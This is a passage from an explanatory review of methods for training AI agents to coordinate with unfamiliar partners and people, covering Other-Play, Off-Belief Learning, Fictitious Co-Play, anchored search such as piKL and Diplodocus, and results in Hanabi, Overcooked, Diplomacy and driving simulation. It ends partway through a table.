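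In Hanabi, Other-Play raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32. For agents that also learned to predict which of their own cards were playable, it raised the score from 17.65 to 22.07. Hu and colleagues asked 20 members of a board game club to each play one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. People lost all three lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% of games with the self-play agent. Two different people played each deck, one with each agent, and the Other-Play agent did better on 15 of the 20 decks and worse on 3.

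Other-Play requires the designer to list the game's symmetries in advance, which is easy for the colours in Hanabi but hard in games where the symmetries are less obvious. It also allows any convention that treats the colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which still works when the colours are shuffled.

### Off-Belief Learning: taking past moves at face value

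Off-Belief Learning prevents such codes by changing how an agent interprets its partner's past moves. Suppose your partner tells you that your newest card is blue, and one in four of the blue cards you could be holding would be playable. If your partner gives this hint 60% of the time when the card is playable and 10% of the time when it isn't, the probability that it is playable rises to

$$\frac{0.25 \times 0.6}{0.25 \times 0.6 + 0.75 \times 0.1} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

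In self-play, those percentages depend on the habits the two copies have developed. Off-Belief Learning replaces them with the percentages for a fixed policy, usually one that acts at random. A random partner is equally likely to give the hint in either case, so the probability stays at one in four, and you learn from the hint only that the card is blue.

*Off-Belief Learning* (2021) describes a method in which a network first learns what the hidden cards are likely to be if all past moves were random, and the agent then learns to play as well as possible given those beliefs. In theory, every run should arrive at the same policy. The training can be repeated in levels, with each level assuming that past moves came from the policy of the level below. Conventions then develop from a shared starting point instead of from chance.

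The method matched Other-Play's self-play scores in Hanabi and scored significantly higher in cross-play. Even its first level, which takes hints literally, did better than any earlier method when paired with an agent that imitates human players.

Training takes a lot of computation, as Chirra and colleagues point out, because the program has to simulate what would happen with cards the players don't hold, and each level needs its own training. The designer also has to decide how many levels to train, and people may not interpret hints the way agents at any of those levels do. In Yōkai, agents at the fourth level scored 4.5 points with their own copies and 2.8 with agents from other runs, while self-play agents scored 7.5 and 1.6.

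### Fictitious Co-Play: practising with many partners

Instead of removing conventions, Strouse and colleagues prepared an agent to meet many of them. They trained 32 cooks by self-play in separate runs and saved each one before training, when it had reached half its final score, and at the end. This gave them a pool $P$ of 96 partners with different habits and levels of skill. They then trained a new agent to do as well as possible with the whole pool:

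$$\max_{\pi}\; \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} J(\pi, p).$$

The partners no longer learn at this stage, so the new agent must do all the adapting. If some partners walk clockwise round the ring and others anticlockwise, the agent has to watch which way its partner is going.

Practising with earlier versions of the partners was essential. When paired with a program that imitated people, the agent delivered 10.6 soups per game if its practice had included those versions, but only 4.7 if it had practised with fully trained partners alone. With an untrained partner, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Also varying the design of the partners' networks gave no further benefit.

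The agent can adapt only if it sees its partner's habits before it has to commit. In the lever game, every fully trained partner pulls a 1-point lever, so the best response is to pull one too and hope it matches. Strouse and colleagues also warn that more complex games may need an unrealistically large pool of partners.

### Do half-trained agents make the same mistakes as beginners?

Fictitious Co-Play uses half-trained agents to represent less skilled people. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) found that the two behave very differently in Overcooked.

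An earlier, half-trained version of a network may make different mistakes from a person who is new to the game. The person already understands what a pot is for but may be slow or press the wrong key, while the network reacts instantly but may not have discovered that soup goes in a dish. Still, Strouse and colleagues found that practising with earlier versions also improved scores with real people, so a partner's mistakes can be useful practice even if a person wouldn't make them.

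In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) tried to make programs' mistakes more like people's by giving the programs human limits. They used Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently, and split the controls so that one player fires the main engine and the other fires the side thrusters.

The limits are based on studies of human perception and movement. A simulated partner sees the game 80 to 110 milliseconds late on average, takes another 60 to 80 milliseconds to press a key, and then must wait before acting again. It also misses small changes in speed and tilt. Each partner has slightly different limits, so the pool varies without needing half-trained agents.

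To see whether the limits made the programs more human, Simmons and colleagues recorded 20 beginners playing alone and compared 22 features of their play with that of programs:

| | People | Programs with human limits | Programs without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-thruster presses per second | 0.94 | 1.62 | 6.12 |
| Average main-engine press | 562 ms | 353 ms | 98 ms |
| Overall distance from people's play | – | 4.12 | 7.41 |

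Two random halves of the human group were typically 1.19 apart on the same distance measure, so even the limited programs were easy to tell from people. On five features, the limited programs were less like people than the unlimited ones were. For instance, they left the controls alone less often.

An agent that practised with these partners then played with several kinds of unfamiliar programs, and did about as well as one trained by Fictitious Co-Play. It did better with partners unlike those it had trained with than with new partners of the same kind, while the opposite was true of the other agents. But partners with human limits were the hardest for every agent, so part of that improvement comes from moving to easier partners. Simmons and colleagues have planned a study with 100 people to test whether practising with realistically limited partners helps an agent play with people.

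### Changing the kitchen instead of the partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, kept plain self-play but gave the agent a different kitchen in every training game. If $\mathcal{M}$ is the collection of kitchens, the agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{m \sim \mathcal{M}}\; J(\pi, \pi; m),$$

which is its average score with its own copy over all of them.

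Varying the kitchen helps with new partners because an agent that always trains in the same one can learn a fixed routine, such as "walk to the third tile and press the button", and expect its partner to follow the matching one. That routine is useless when the pots and counters keep moving. The agent has to learn something more general, such as taking onions to a free pot and staying out of the other cook's way, which is also more likely to suit a new partner. It also meets many more situations, and unfamiliar situations had caused much of the cross-play gap in the original kitchens.

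Jha and colleagues first tried this in a small game where two agents have to reach different green squares. When the positions are fixed, agents trained by self-play settle on a rule such as "I go up, you go down", which fails with an agent that learned the opposite rule. Agents trained with random positions scored 0.931 with partners from other training runs, close to the 0.955 that a perfectly adaptive agent would earn.

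For Overcooked, they wrote a generator that can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens and left the five standard ones out of training. On average, the resulting agents had higher cross-play scores in those five kitchens than agents trained in them. In 100 new kitchens, agents trained by Fictitious Co-Play in a single kitchen scored zero.

Changing the kitchen doesn't remove every convention, however. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* describes eight agents trained this way in separate runs. When holding an onion in one corner of Coordination Ring, some preferred to go clockwise and others anticlockwise. In another game, where two agents have to meet at one of two goals, such agents coped with new goal positions but did much worse with new partners.

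The paper's own method, Cross-Environment Co-Play, therefore varies both partners and kitchens. It trains a new agent in many kitchens with a pool of agents that have each trained across many kitchens, along with their earlier versions. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine the two kinds of variety without much success. Cross-Environment Co-Play adds a second task, in which the agent predicts what the kitchen will look like one step later. To do this well, the agent has to anticipate what its partner will do. Without this task, the method's cross-play scores were clearly lower.

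The agent seems to learn how skilled its partner is. From the agent's internal state, a simple classifier could identify whether the partner came from early, middle or late in training. The agent also acted on this difference. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent was holding an onion, the nearest pot contained one onion, and another pot contained two. With a fully trained partner, it usually used the nearest pot, since the partner could be expected to bring the missing onion. With a less trained partner, it tended to walk to the other pot so that at least one soup would start cooking.

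### Sending partners on a detour

A designer can also make partners behave differently without building new kitchens. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, did this by choosing a state $\tilde s$ and taking points from the partner whenever it came close:

$$\tilde R = R - \frac{\alpha}{\lVert s - \tilde s \rVert + \epsilon}.$$

Here $R$ is the normal reward, $s$ the new state, $\alpha$ the size of the penalty, and $\epsilon$ a small number that prevents division by zero. If the penalty falls on part of the clockwise route, the partner learns to go the other way. It still tries to deliver soup, so its play is unusual but sensible. The main agent practises partly with such partners and partly with a copy of itself. It earns the normal reward throughout and never learns which state its partner is avoiding.

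Some states, such as picking up a dish, can't be avoided without ruining the game. The program estimates how much each penalty lowers the score and gradually stops choosing the penalties that lower it most.

These are the average cross-play scores that Kang and colleagues report for two of the kitchens:

| Training method | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 41 | 32 |
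| Fictitious Co-Play | 166 | 107 |
| Changing the kitchen | 175 | 52 |
| State blocking | 316 | 168 |

The comparison somewhat favours state blocking, because Kang and colleagues tuned its settings for each environment, while the agents trained across kitchens had never practised in these two. But the unusual partners clearly mattered, because without them the same agent's score in Counter Circuit fell from 168 to 38.

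The method shares a weakness with Fictitious Co-Play, because both depend on partners that cover the habits the agent will meet. More players make more conventions possible, and the designer may need to block several states at once.

### Changing your mind about a partner

People also change their approach during a game. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) introduces TALENTS, an agent that keeps updating its estimate of what kind of partner it has. Its developers recorded games between programs, trained a network to summarise each player's behaviour, and sorted the summaries into groups. They then trained the agent to respond well to each group.

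During a game, TALENTS gives each group $c$ a weight $w_c$. After every move by the partner, it increases the weights of the groups that made the move likely:

$$\tilde w_c \propto w_c\, p(a \mid c)^{\eta}, \qquad w_c^{\text{new}} = (1-\alpha)\,\tilde w_c + \frac{\alpha}{K}.$$

Here $p(a \mid c)$ is the probability that a partner in group $c$ makes move $a$, $K$ is the number of groups, and $\eta$ sets how strongly each move counts. The small number $\alpha$ keeps any group's weight from falling to nearly zero.

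Suppose there are two groups and the agent is 99.99% sure that its partner belongs to the first. The partner then changes approach, and each new move is four times as likely for a member of the second group as for a member of the first. With $\eta = 1$ and no minimum weight, the agent needs seven moves before it considers the second group more likely. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the weight of the second group never falls below 5%, and two moves are enough. In simulated games where the developers swapped the partner halfway through, a version without the minimum weight failed to adjust and scored less in the second half.

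TALENTS can choose only among the groups it knows, so a person unlike any of the recorded programs gets the response meant for the nearest group. It also did poorly in simulation in a kitchen where neither cook can finish a soup alone, scoring 34 to 57, while a simpler agent trained directly with the same pools of partners scored 50 to 79. The developers think TALENTS did worse because it practised with many unhelpful partners and so rarely earned points to learn from.

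### How did these agents do with people?

All five Overcooked agents have played with real people:

| Agent | People | Kitchens | Team score compared with other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play, 2021 | 114 | 5 | Higher than self-play, population training and an agent trained with an imitation of people |
| Changing the kitchen, 2025 | 80 | 2 | Higher than self-play and Fictitious Co-Play, lower than E3T |
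| TALENTS, 2025 | 119 | 3 | Higher than two agents trained with pools of programs |
| State blocking, 2026 | 40 | 5 | Highest in every kitchen |
| Cross-Environment Co-Play, November 2026 | 73 | 2 | Higher than changing the kitchen alone and four methods that use pools of partners |

In Strouse and colleagues' trial, each person played 20 one-minute games with various agents. People delivered more soups with the Fictitious Co-Play agent than with any of the three alternatives ($p < 0.001$) and preferred it to each. It coped better with some of the habits that had caused trouble in Carroll and colleagues' experiments. In kitchens with two pots, it used them almost equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one. One participant said that some partners "seemed to get 'stuck' until I moved out of their way".

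The most informative result for an agent's designer may be that people preferred agents that earned fewer points. In Jha and colleagues' study, E3T, a form of self-play in which the partner sometimes acts at random and the agent learns to predict its moves, scored higher with people than agents trained across kitchens. But people rated the agents trained across kitchens as better partners, and those that had also practised briefly in the test kitchen were rated significantly higher than E3T ($p < 0.01$). Agents trained across kitchens also bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that such an agent follows a person's lead even when the person's plan is poor, which lowers the score but makes the agent pleasanter to work with.

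Team scores differed significantly between agents in the TALENTS trial ($F(2,166) = 5.76$), and TALENTS scored higher than both alternatives. People also trusted it more, and found the teamwork smoother, than with the simpler agent trained with a pool. The developers had slowed all the agents to human speed, so TALENTS didn't score higher by acting faster than people can.

People playing with Kang and colleagues' agent had the fewest collisions per delivery and gave it the highest ratings for smooth teamwork. In the November 2026 trial, people scored significantly higher with Cross-Environment Co-Play, which had never trained in either test kitchen, than with the five alternatives. They also rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

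Together, these trials are good evidence that varied practice prepares an agent for people in Overcooked, but much weaker evidence about which method is best. Each new agent's designers ran its trial and chose what to compare it with, and no trial included TALENTS, state blocking and Cross-Environment Co-Play together. The older methods also performed very differently from study to study. E3T had the highest score with people in Jha and colleagues' trial, which used Coordination Ring and Counter Circuit, but its cross-play score in Counter Circuit was only 38 when Kang and colleagues trained it. Either the two versions of E3T differed, or cross-play is a poor guide to how well an agent plays with people.

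The trials also don't show that data from people is unnecessary. Strouse and colleagues' agent beat one trained with an imitation of people, but they had recorded only five games per kitchen and kept half of that data for testing. A better imitation might have produced a stronger rival. They also chose which agents to test partly by their scores with simulated partners, including an imitation of people, so human data played a small part in that choice.

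### Language models that write the policy

In the most recent approach, Chirra and colleagues gave language models the rules of a game and asked them to write a policy as an ordinary computer program, instead of training a network to play. Each model had up to two hours to test its program by having it play with a copy of itself, and to revise it. The model couldn't see programs from other runs, but it was told that its policy would have to work with partners written independently. The finished program played without help from the model.

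In the OvercookedV2 kitchen where a cook can press a button to reveal the recipe, the results were:

| Method | With own copy | With other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 154 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 122 | 4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 64 | 46 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 138 | 137 |

Programs written by GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, scored somewhat lower with copies of themselves than self-play agents do, but lost almost nothing when paired with unfamiliar partners. Programs by the strongest models beat every earlier method in cross-play in all six OvercookedV2 kitchens. In two of these, the cooks have to settle on a convention during the game. Some programs signalled what they were about to do, detected when a partner wasn't following, and switched to something else.

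The results depended on the instructions as well as the models' ability. When Chirra and colleagues instead asked for programs that would score as high as possible with a copy of themselves, more capable models wrote programs with higher self-play scores and a larger gap between self-play and cross-play, since a model that programs better can also write a better private code.

Two results suggest that the models didn't succeed just because they had read about these kitchens. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the six when asked, and the models' programs also worked together in two kitchens that Chirra and colleagues had just invented. A broader kind of shared knowledge is harder to rule out. Language models learn from much of the same human writing, so two of them may find the same solution natural, as two people might both choose a famous landmark as a meeting place. Programs by OpenAI's and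 Anthropic's models also worked well together, but those models share much of that background too.

This background could help with cooperation because it comes from people, but that also means these programs use human data, unlike self-play.

### Agreement between runs is not agreement with people

In Hanabi, researchers can test directly whether agents that agree with each other also agree with people. Chirra and colleagues tested agents with two kinds of stand-in for people: bots trained on records of human games, and the Will-Hanabi bot, which players wrote to follow a published set of human conventions called H-group. They gave some of the language models they tested the beginners' level of these conventions in writing.

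| Agent | With own copy | With other runs | With human-trained bots | With Will-Hanabi bot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| Self-play with a bonus for random play | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Off-Belief Learning, level 6 | 24.35 | 24.32 | 14.92 | 5.56 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 19.69 | 19.43 | 17.02 | 12.09 |
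| GPT-6 Astra with written conventions | 21.53 | 21.11 | 17.87 | 19.98 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
| Hybrid using GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

Forkel and colleagues' bonus for random play raised the score when agents from different training runs played together from 15.63 to 24.43 out of 25, but it didn't improve the score with human-trained bots. That score was about two points lower than for plain self-play, although results for the self-play agents varied enough that the drop may be due to chance. Agents from all the runs had learned to play in much the same way, which differed from how people play.

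The same is true of the two versions of Off-Belief Learning. The one that scored higher between runs scored almost five points lower than the other with the human-trained bots. The two versions differ in learning algorithm as well as level.

These averages count a game as zero if the pair loses all its lives. An average of 11.64 could therefore mean that a pair scores 20 in 58% of games and nothing in the rest. Hu and colleagues let pairs keep their points after losing all their lives, so their results with people aren't comparable with those in the table.

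Written conventions helped the models most when they played with the Will-Hanabi bot, which follows those conventions. GPT-6 Astra's score with the bot rose from 12.09 to 19.98 and Claude Fable 5.1's from 14.87 to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. Even without the written conventions, both models did far better with this bot than the agents trained by self-play or Off-Belief Learning. They probably knew some of the conventions already, since the models in the study earned 83% to 89% of the points when asked to recall them.

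The written rules made little difference with the human-trained bots. GPT-6 Astra's score rose slightly and Claude Fable 5.1's fell slightly. People who play Hanabi don't all follow the same beginners' guide, so an agent that strictly follows one may still misread them.

The programs' main weakness was that they scored three to five points less with their own copies than the trained networks did. Chirra and colleagues suspect that it is hard to write explicit rules for drawing conclusions from a long series of hints. Their hybrid method therefore trains a network by self-play but penalises it for departing from the program's choices:

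$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{SP} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln \pi(a_{\text{code}} \mid \tau)\right].$$

The first term is the usual self-play objective, written so that lower is better. In the second, $a_{\text{code}}$ is the move the program would make and $\tau$ is everything the player has seen so far. The penalty is large when the network gives that move a low probability, and $\lambda$, set to 0.2, is the penalty's weight. The program steers the network towards human conventions, and the network learns to use them well through self-play.

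The hybrid nearly matched the best networks in games between runs and had the highest scores with both kinds of stand-in. It scored higher with the Will-Hanabi bot than that bot does with a copy of itself. But it needed conventions that players had already worked out and written down, which many activities don't have.

Chirra and colleagues tested no human participants, and they caution against treating their results as evidence that these agents would work safely or effectively with people. A bot follows its rules however strange its partner's hints are, but in Siu and colleagues' Hanabi study, some people gave up on an agent they couldn't understand.

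## How much does human data repair?

Recordings of people capture the habits people happen to have, which self-play can't supply. An agent that only copies the recordings plays poorly. It works better to use them to keep an agent close to human habits while it searches for stronger moves. Agents built this way have played Diplomacy at expert level and worked well with strangers in Hanabi, though expert Hanabi players still did better with each other. The evidence for driving comes entirely from simulation.

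### Why not simply copy people?

A cloned policy often plays worse than the people it copies. Jacob and colleagues point out that the strongest version of Maia, which learned from chess players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below their level except in very fast games. Programs that imitate Go masters have reached only a mid-expert level on online servers. Strong players look ahead, and a network that picks moves without doing so can't fully reproduce the moves they find. A clone of weak players can play better than they do, because their mistakes differ from person to person and partly average out.

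Clones also fail in unfamiliar situations. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, cloned a driver from 30 minutes of recordings. The clone matched 97–99% of the recorded actions but reached its destination only 44% of the time when it drove through new scenes in a simulator.

A scene lasts 80 steps, so if a clone makes a mistake in 1% of its steps, its chance of finishing without one is $0.99^{80} \approx 0.45$. After the first mistake, the car may be going too fast or be too far left. Such situations are rare in the recordings, so another mistake becomes more likely. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes a clone that never learned to slow down and steer around a braking car, because its training data contained too few of the dangerous moments before a stop.

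A third problem affects agents that train with a clone as their partner. In Overcooked, such an agent did better with people than self-play agents did. But training rewards anything that raises the score with the clone, including tricks that work only because the clone is flawed. Suppose a cloned Hanabi player happens to play the right card whenever it gets a hint that people never give. The agent will learn to give that hint, which would confuse a person.

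Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) saw signs of this in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. Their cloned Hanabi player averaged 19.72 points when paired with a copy of itself. An agent trained as a best response to the clone averaged 23.19 when paired with it, which they considered suspiciously high for such a weak partner.

### Anchoring a search to human play

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, looks for good actions but charges the agent for departing from a clone. The clone is called the anchor policy, $\tau$. If $Q(a)$ is the score the agent expects from action $a$, it chooses the policy $\pi$ that maximises

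$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q(a) \;-\; \lambda \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}.$$

The first sum is the average score. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which gives the method its name. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they differ more. The number $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the anchor.

To find the best policy, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from one action to another. At the maximum this can't change the total, so the quantity

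$$Q(a) - \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

must be the same for every action. Solving for $\pi(a)$ and making the probabilities add up to 1 gives

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\tau(a)\,e^{Q(a)/\lambda}}{\sum_b \tau(b)\,e^{Q(b)/\lambda}}.$$

The agent multiplies the human probability of each action by a factor that grows with the action's value. Suppose a Diplomacy player has two possible orders. People choose the usual one 90% of the time, and it leads to an average final score of 0.20. The unusual one leads to an average of 0.25.

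| Order | Expected score | Anchor policy | $\lambda = 0.1$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.20 | 90% | 85% | 6% |
| Unusual | 0.25 | 10% | 15% | 94% |

With the high $\lambda$, the agent plays much like a person, but slightly better. With the low $\lambda$, it nearly always takes the extra points.

If both orders were worth the same, the agent would keep the human proportions at any $\lambda$, so human data can influence which convention it adopts. In the ring-shaped kitchen, an anchor built from data on people who walk anticlockwise would make both copies favour that direction from the start, instead of leaving it to chance.

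In Diplomacy, the value of an order also depends on what everyone else does. So the search picks orders for all seven players, calculates what each player's alternatives would have scored, updates the probabilities with a version of the formula above, and repeats this many times. As in self-play, one procedure chooses for everybody, but here it keeps every player's choices close to human play.

In chess and Go, the search that AlphaZero uses already has a similar pull towards moves to which its network gives a high probability. Jacob and colleagues only had to supply a network trained on people and adjust the strength of the pull. In Go, this raised the accuracy of predicting professionals' moves from 57.8% to 58.5%. With some settings, the search predicted people better than the clone did and beat the clone in more than 90% of games.

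### Why Diplodocus expects others to play differently from itself

Bakhtin and colleagues built their 2022 Diplomacy program, Diplodocus, on this search. It trained much as DORA did, but with the anchored search choosing the orders in its practice games. Instead of using a single $\lambda$, the program draws a value for each player at random from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 at each step of the search. When it chooses the order it will play, it uses 0.0001, except on the first turn, when it uses higher values to make its openings more varied and more like people's.

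The mixture represents a population in which some players find the best order and others stick to habit. A single $\lambda$ makes poor orders exponentially unlikely, so it can badly underestimate the chance of an unusual move. In the example above, if half the players have $\lambda = 0.1$ and half have 0.01, the unusual order has a probability of about 55%.

Diplodocus uses a low $\lambda$ for itself because its aim is to score well with people, not to imitate them. At 0.1 it would copy human habits that lose points. But if it assumed that everyone else also had a $\lambda$ of 0.0001, the anchor would hardly affect its predictions, and it would be close to plain self-play again. The other players don't know which type Diplodocus is, so the search models them as responding to a player who could be any of the four types.

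### Sixty-two people and four programs

Bakhtin and colleagues tested two versions of Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one. Being paid by the hour gave them less reason to collude.

Diplodocus-High trained with higher values of $\lambda$ than Diplodocus-Low. BRBot trained as a best response to a clone. Each program played 50 games, and an equal share of the points was 14.3%:

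| Program | Average score | Standard error | Rank among the 43 who played at least five games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% | 4 | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| BRBot | 23% | 4 | 6 |
| DORA, self-play only | 13% | 3 | 32 |

Bakhtin and colleagues caution that these margins of error are too wide to show conclusively that Diplodocus is better than the best people, or even better than BRBot. The 4-point lead over BRBot is smaller than its standard error, which is nearly 6 points if the results are independent. The 14-point lead over DORA is almost three times its standard error. So the tournament gives good evidence that human data helped, but little evidence that anchoring works better than training against a clone.

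Other evidence does favour anchoring. In games among programs, the two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%, with standard errors of only 1 point. Three expert players reviewed the tournament games without knowing which program was which. All three picked a version of Diplodocus as the strongest, and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

DORA's 13% is not as bad as its rank suggests. Its six opponents shared the other 87%, an average of 14.5% each, so DORA did nearly as well as the average participant. The company running the tournament ended many of the first 80 or so games too early, a flaw that affects all the results.

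### Starting from human data isn't enough

A simpler approach is to start with a clone and improve it through self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this with DORA's training method in 2021, and longer training made the agent worse at playing with outsiders. In 2022 they measured the drift from human play directly, by checking how often each program's most probable order matched what people did in about 630 games kept out of training.

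The version that used human data only as a starting point moved away from human play as training continued, as did DORA. Diplodocus-High kept improving its score while still predicting people well. In the games among programs, the version that started from human data scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%.

Starting from human play does not constrain the agent once training begins. If two copies can score slightly higher by both adopting an unusual order, self-play rewards the change, and many such changes can take the agent far from human play. The anchor penalizes each departure throughout training, so the agent makes only those that raise its score by more than the penalty.

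### Anchored search with Hanabi players

Hu and colleagues used anchoring at three stages in Hanabi. They first cloned the players from about 240,000 games on the website BoardGameArena. Then they used anchored search to generate games by stronger but still human-like players, and trained an improved human model on those games. The new model averaged about 22 to 23 points when paired with a copy of itself, depending on the strength of the anchor, compared with 19.72 for the clone.

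Next, they trained an agent as a best response to the improved model, with a small penalty for departing from the clone. Finally, the agent searched during play, mainly to avoid disastrous moves in unfamiliar situations, while staying close to its trained policy.

In the first experiment, 56 people of varied ability each played with this agent, with a plain best response to the clone, and with a human expert who had played for more than 500 hours. Players could not chat and did not know who their partner was, and the programs paused before moving so that their timing would not identify them. A pair that lost all its lives scored zero.

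| Participants | Number | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the anchored agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
| Beginners | 17 | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| Intermediate players | 23 | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| Experts | 14 | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The first row also includes two complete newcomers. The difference between the two agents is well within the margin of error. Both scored higher than the human experts overall, but the standard errors in that row are 1.3 to 1.5 points, so that lead is uncertain too. Experts did best with each other, probably because they share well-known conventions. Their hints to beginners may well have relied on conventions the beginners had never learned.

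Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The anchored agent averaged 22.23 points and the plain best response 21.21 ($p = 0.097$). The anchored agent reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of games, compared with 23% for the plain best response ($p = 0.058$). Both differences favour anchoring, but neither is significant at the usual 0.05 level, and the experiment can't show which of the three stages helped. The results show more clearly that, with enough recordings, even a plain best response to a clone can be a good partner.

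### A stand-in for Hanabi players

Few researchers can afford trials like these. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025), Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues therefore built human proxies that anyone can test an agent with online. They trained clones to imitate human play in 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live, then improved them by self-play, penalizing departures from the original clones.

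In two-player games with their own copies, the clones lost all their lives and scored zero 11% to 18% of the time. In three-player games, this happened 66% to 76% of the time. After the anchored self-play, all four proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in three ways that the proxies still played like people:

- They paired the proxies with the clones. These pairs usually either coordinated very well or failed completely, which suggests shared conventions but also shows how fragile the clones remained.
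- They had the proxies predict moves in human games that the clones hadn't trained on. The two-player proxies were right 63% of the time, 3 and 8 percentage points less often than their clones.
- They compared how often the proxies gave hints, and how much they knew about the cards they played, with the human games. The figures were nearly identical.

All three checks use the same collection of games or clones made from it. Dizdarević and colleagues acknowledge that the ultimate test would be to have people play with the proxies, which they haven't done.

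They keep the proxies and most of the games private so that nobody can train an agent specifically for the test. Entrants get 1,858 two-player games to learn from, must register in advance, and have one attempt of 1,000 games. These were some of the first two-player results:

| Agent | Human games behind it | Score with the proxies | Cross-entropy with people's moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 | 1.33 |
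| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Clone improved by anchored self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 | 0.96 |
| Self-play | None | 10.16 | 12.60 |
| Clone | 1,858 | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| Best response to a clone, full data | About 101,000 | 22.59 | 5.00 |

The small collection of human games didn't help enough to beat a method that uses none. The full collection did, although that agent had an advantage because the proxies came from the same games. The clone predicted people's moves best but was by far the worst partner. This can happen because one mistake can end a Hanabi game with a score of zero but hardly changes an average over thousands of predictions.

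### Can self-play alone teach a car to drive among people?

Driving depends on conventions too, such as who goes first at a junction. But Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues argue in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) that self-play can produce robust, natural driving without any human data. In their simulator, Gigaflow, one policy controlled all the road users, up to 150 in each world. The policy drove 1.6 billion km in training, then beat the best earlier programs on three standard driving tests it had not trained for.

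The policy learned from no human recordings, but its designers still gave it some human conventions. It earned rewards for staying centred and aligned with its lane, and lost points for running red lights and stop signs. Because it was rewarded for following the lane's direction, self-play didn't have to discover which side of the road people use. Each agent weighted the rewards and penalties differently, so the policy also met reckless drivers in training.

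In a simulation where copies of the policy controlled all the traffic, with settings that put safety first, a car drove for 17.5 years, or more than 3 million km, between incidents. This figure measures how well the policy drives with copies of itself. The three standard tests are better evidence, because other programs controlled the traffic. In one of them, the policy had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five to be avoidable and the policy's fault.

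Cornelisse and Vinitsky tested the opposite approach in 2024. They gave agents a reward only for reaching their destination and anchored some of them to the clone made from 30 minutes of driving. Unlike piKL, they measured the divergence from the clone's side, as $\sum_a \tau(a)\ln(\tau(a)/\pi(a))$, which mainly penalises an agent for neglecting actions people take. They then compared driving among copies with driving among recorded cars, in 10,000 new scenes:

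| Agent | Collisions among copies | Collisions among recorded cars | Reached destination among recorded cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 14.1% | 14.4% | 44.0% |
| Self-play | 8.9% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 6.4% | 14.7% | 76.3% |

Self-play agents collided three times as often when the other cars followed human recordings. Anchoring removed much of that increase. But recorded cars don't react, so if an agent reaches a junction two seconds earlier than the original driver did, a recorded car may drive into it where a person would have braked. This favours agents that keep to human timing. Cornelisse and Vinitsky partly acknowledge this when they call the test imperfect.

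Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, repeated the idea with far more self-play and separately counted the collisions that the agent caused. Driving among recorded cars, an agent trained by pure self-play caused a collision in 2.1% of scenes. Anchoring to 30 minutes of human driving reduced this to 0.7%, compared with 1.6% for a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of recordings. Anchoring to 30 hours brought no clear further reduction. The anchored cars also kept larger gaps and gave way more often.

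The overall benefit was smaller than the reduction in collisions, because the agent anchored to 30 minutes of driving left the road more often, in 1.4% of scenes compared with 0.6% for pure self-play. The two completed almost the same share of scenes without colliding or leaving the road, 96.8% and 96.7%. In 200 especially difficult scenes, the anchored agents still caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time.

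These results don't refute Cusumano-Towner and colleagues, because the pure self-play agents in the comparison lacked Gigaflow's detailed rewards and varied driving styles. The studies also used different tests:

| Study | Human driving used for imitation | Other road users in the tests |
|---|---|---|
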